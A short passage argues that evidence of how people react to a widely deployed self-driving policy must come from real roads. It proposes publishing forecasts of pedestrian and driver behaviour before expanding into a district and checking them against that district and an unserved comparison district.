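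Evidence of how people respond to a widely used driving policy has to come from real roads. Before expanding into a new district, an operator could publish a forecast of how often pedestrians will step into the road and drivers will cut in as its share of the traffic grows. It could then compare the forecast with what happens there and in a similar district that the service hasn't reached. This would show whether anyone can predict the utility of a policy that thousands of cars follow.
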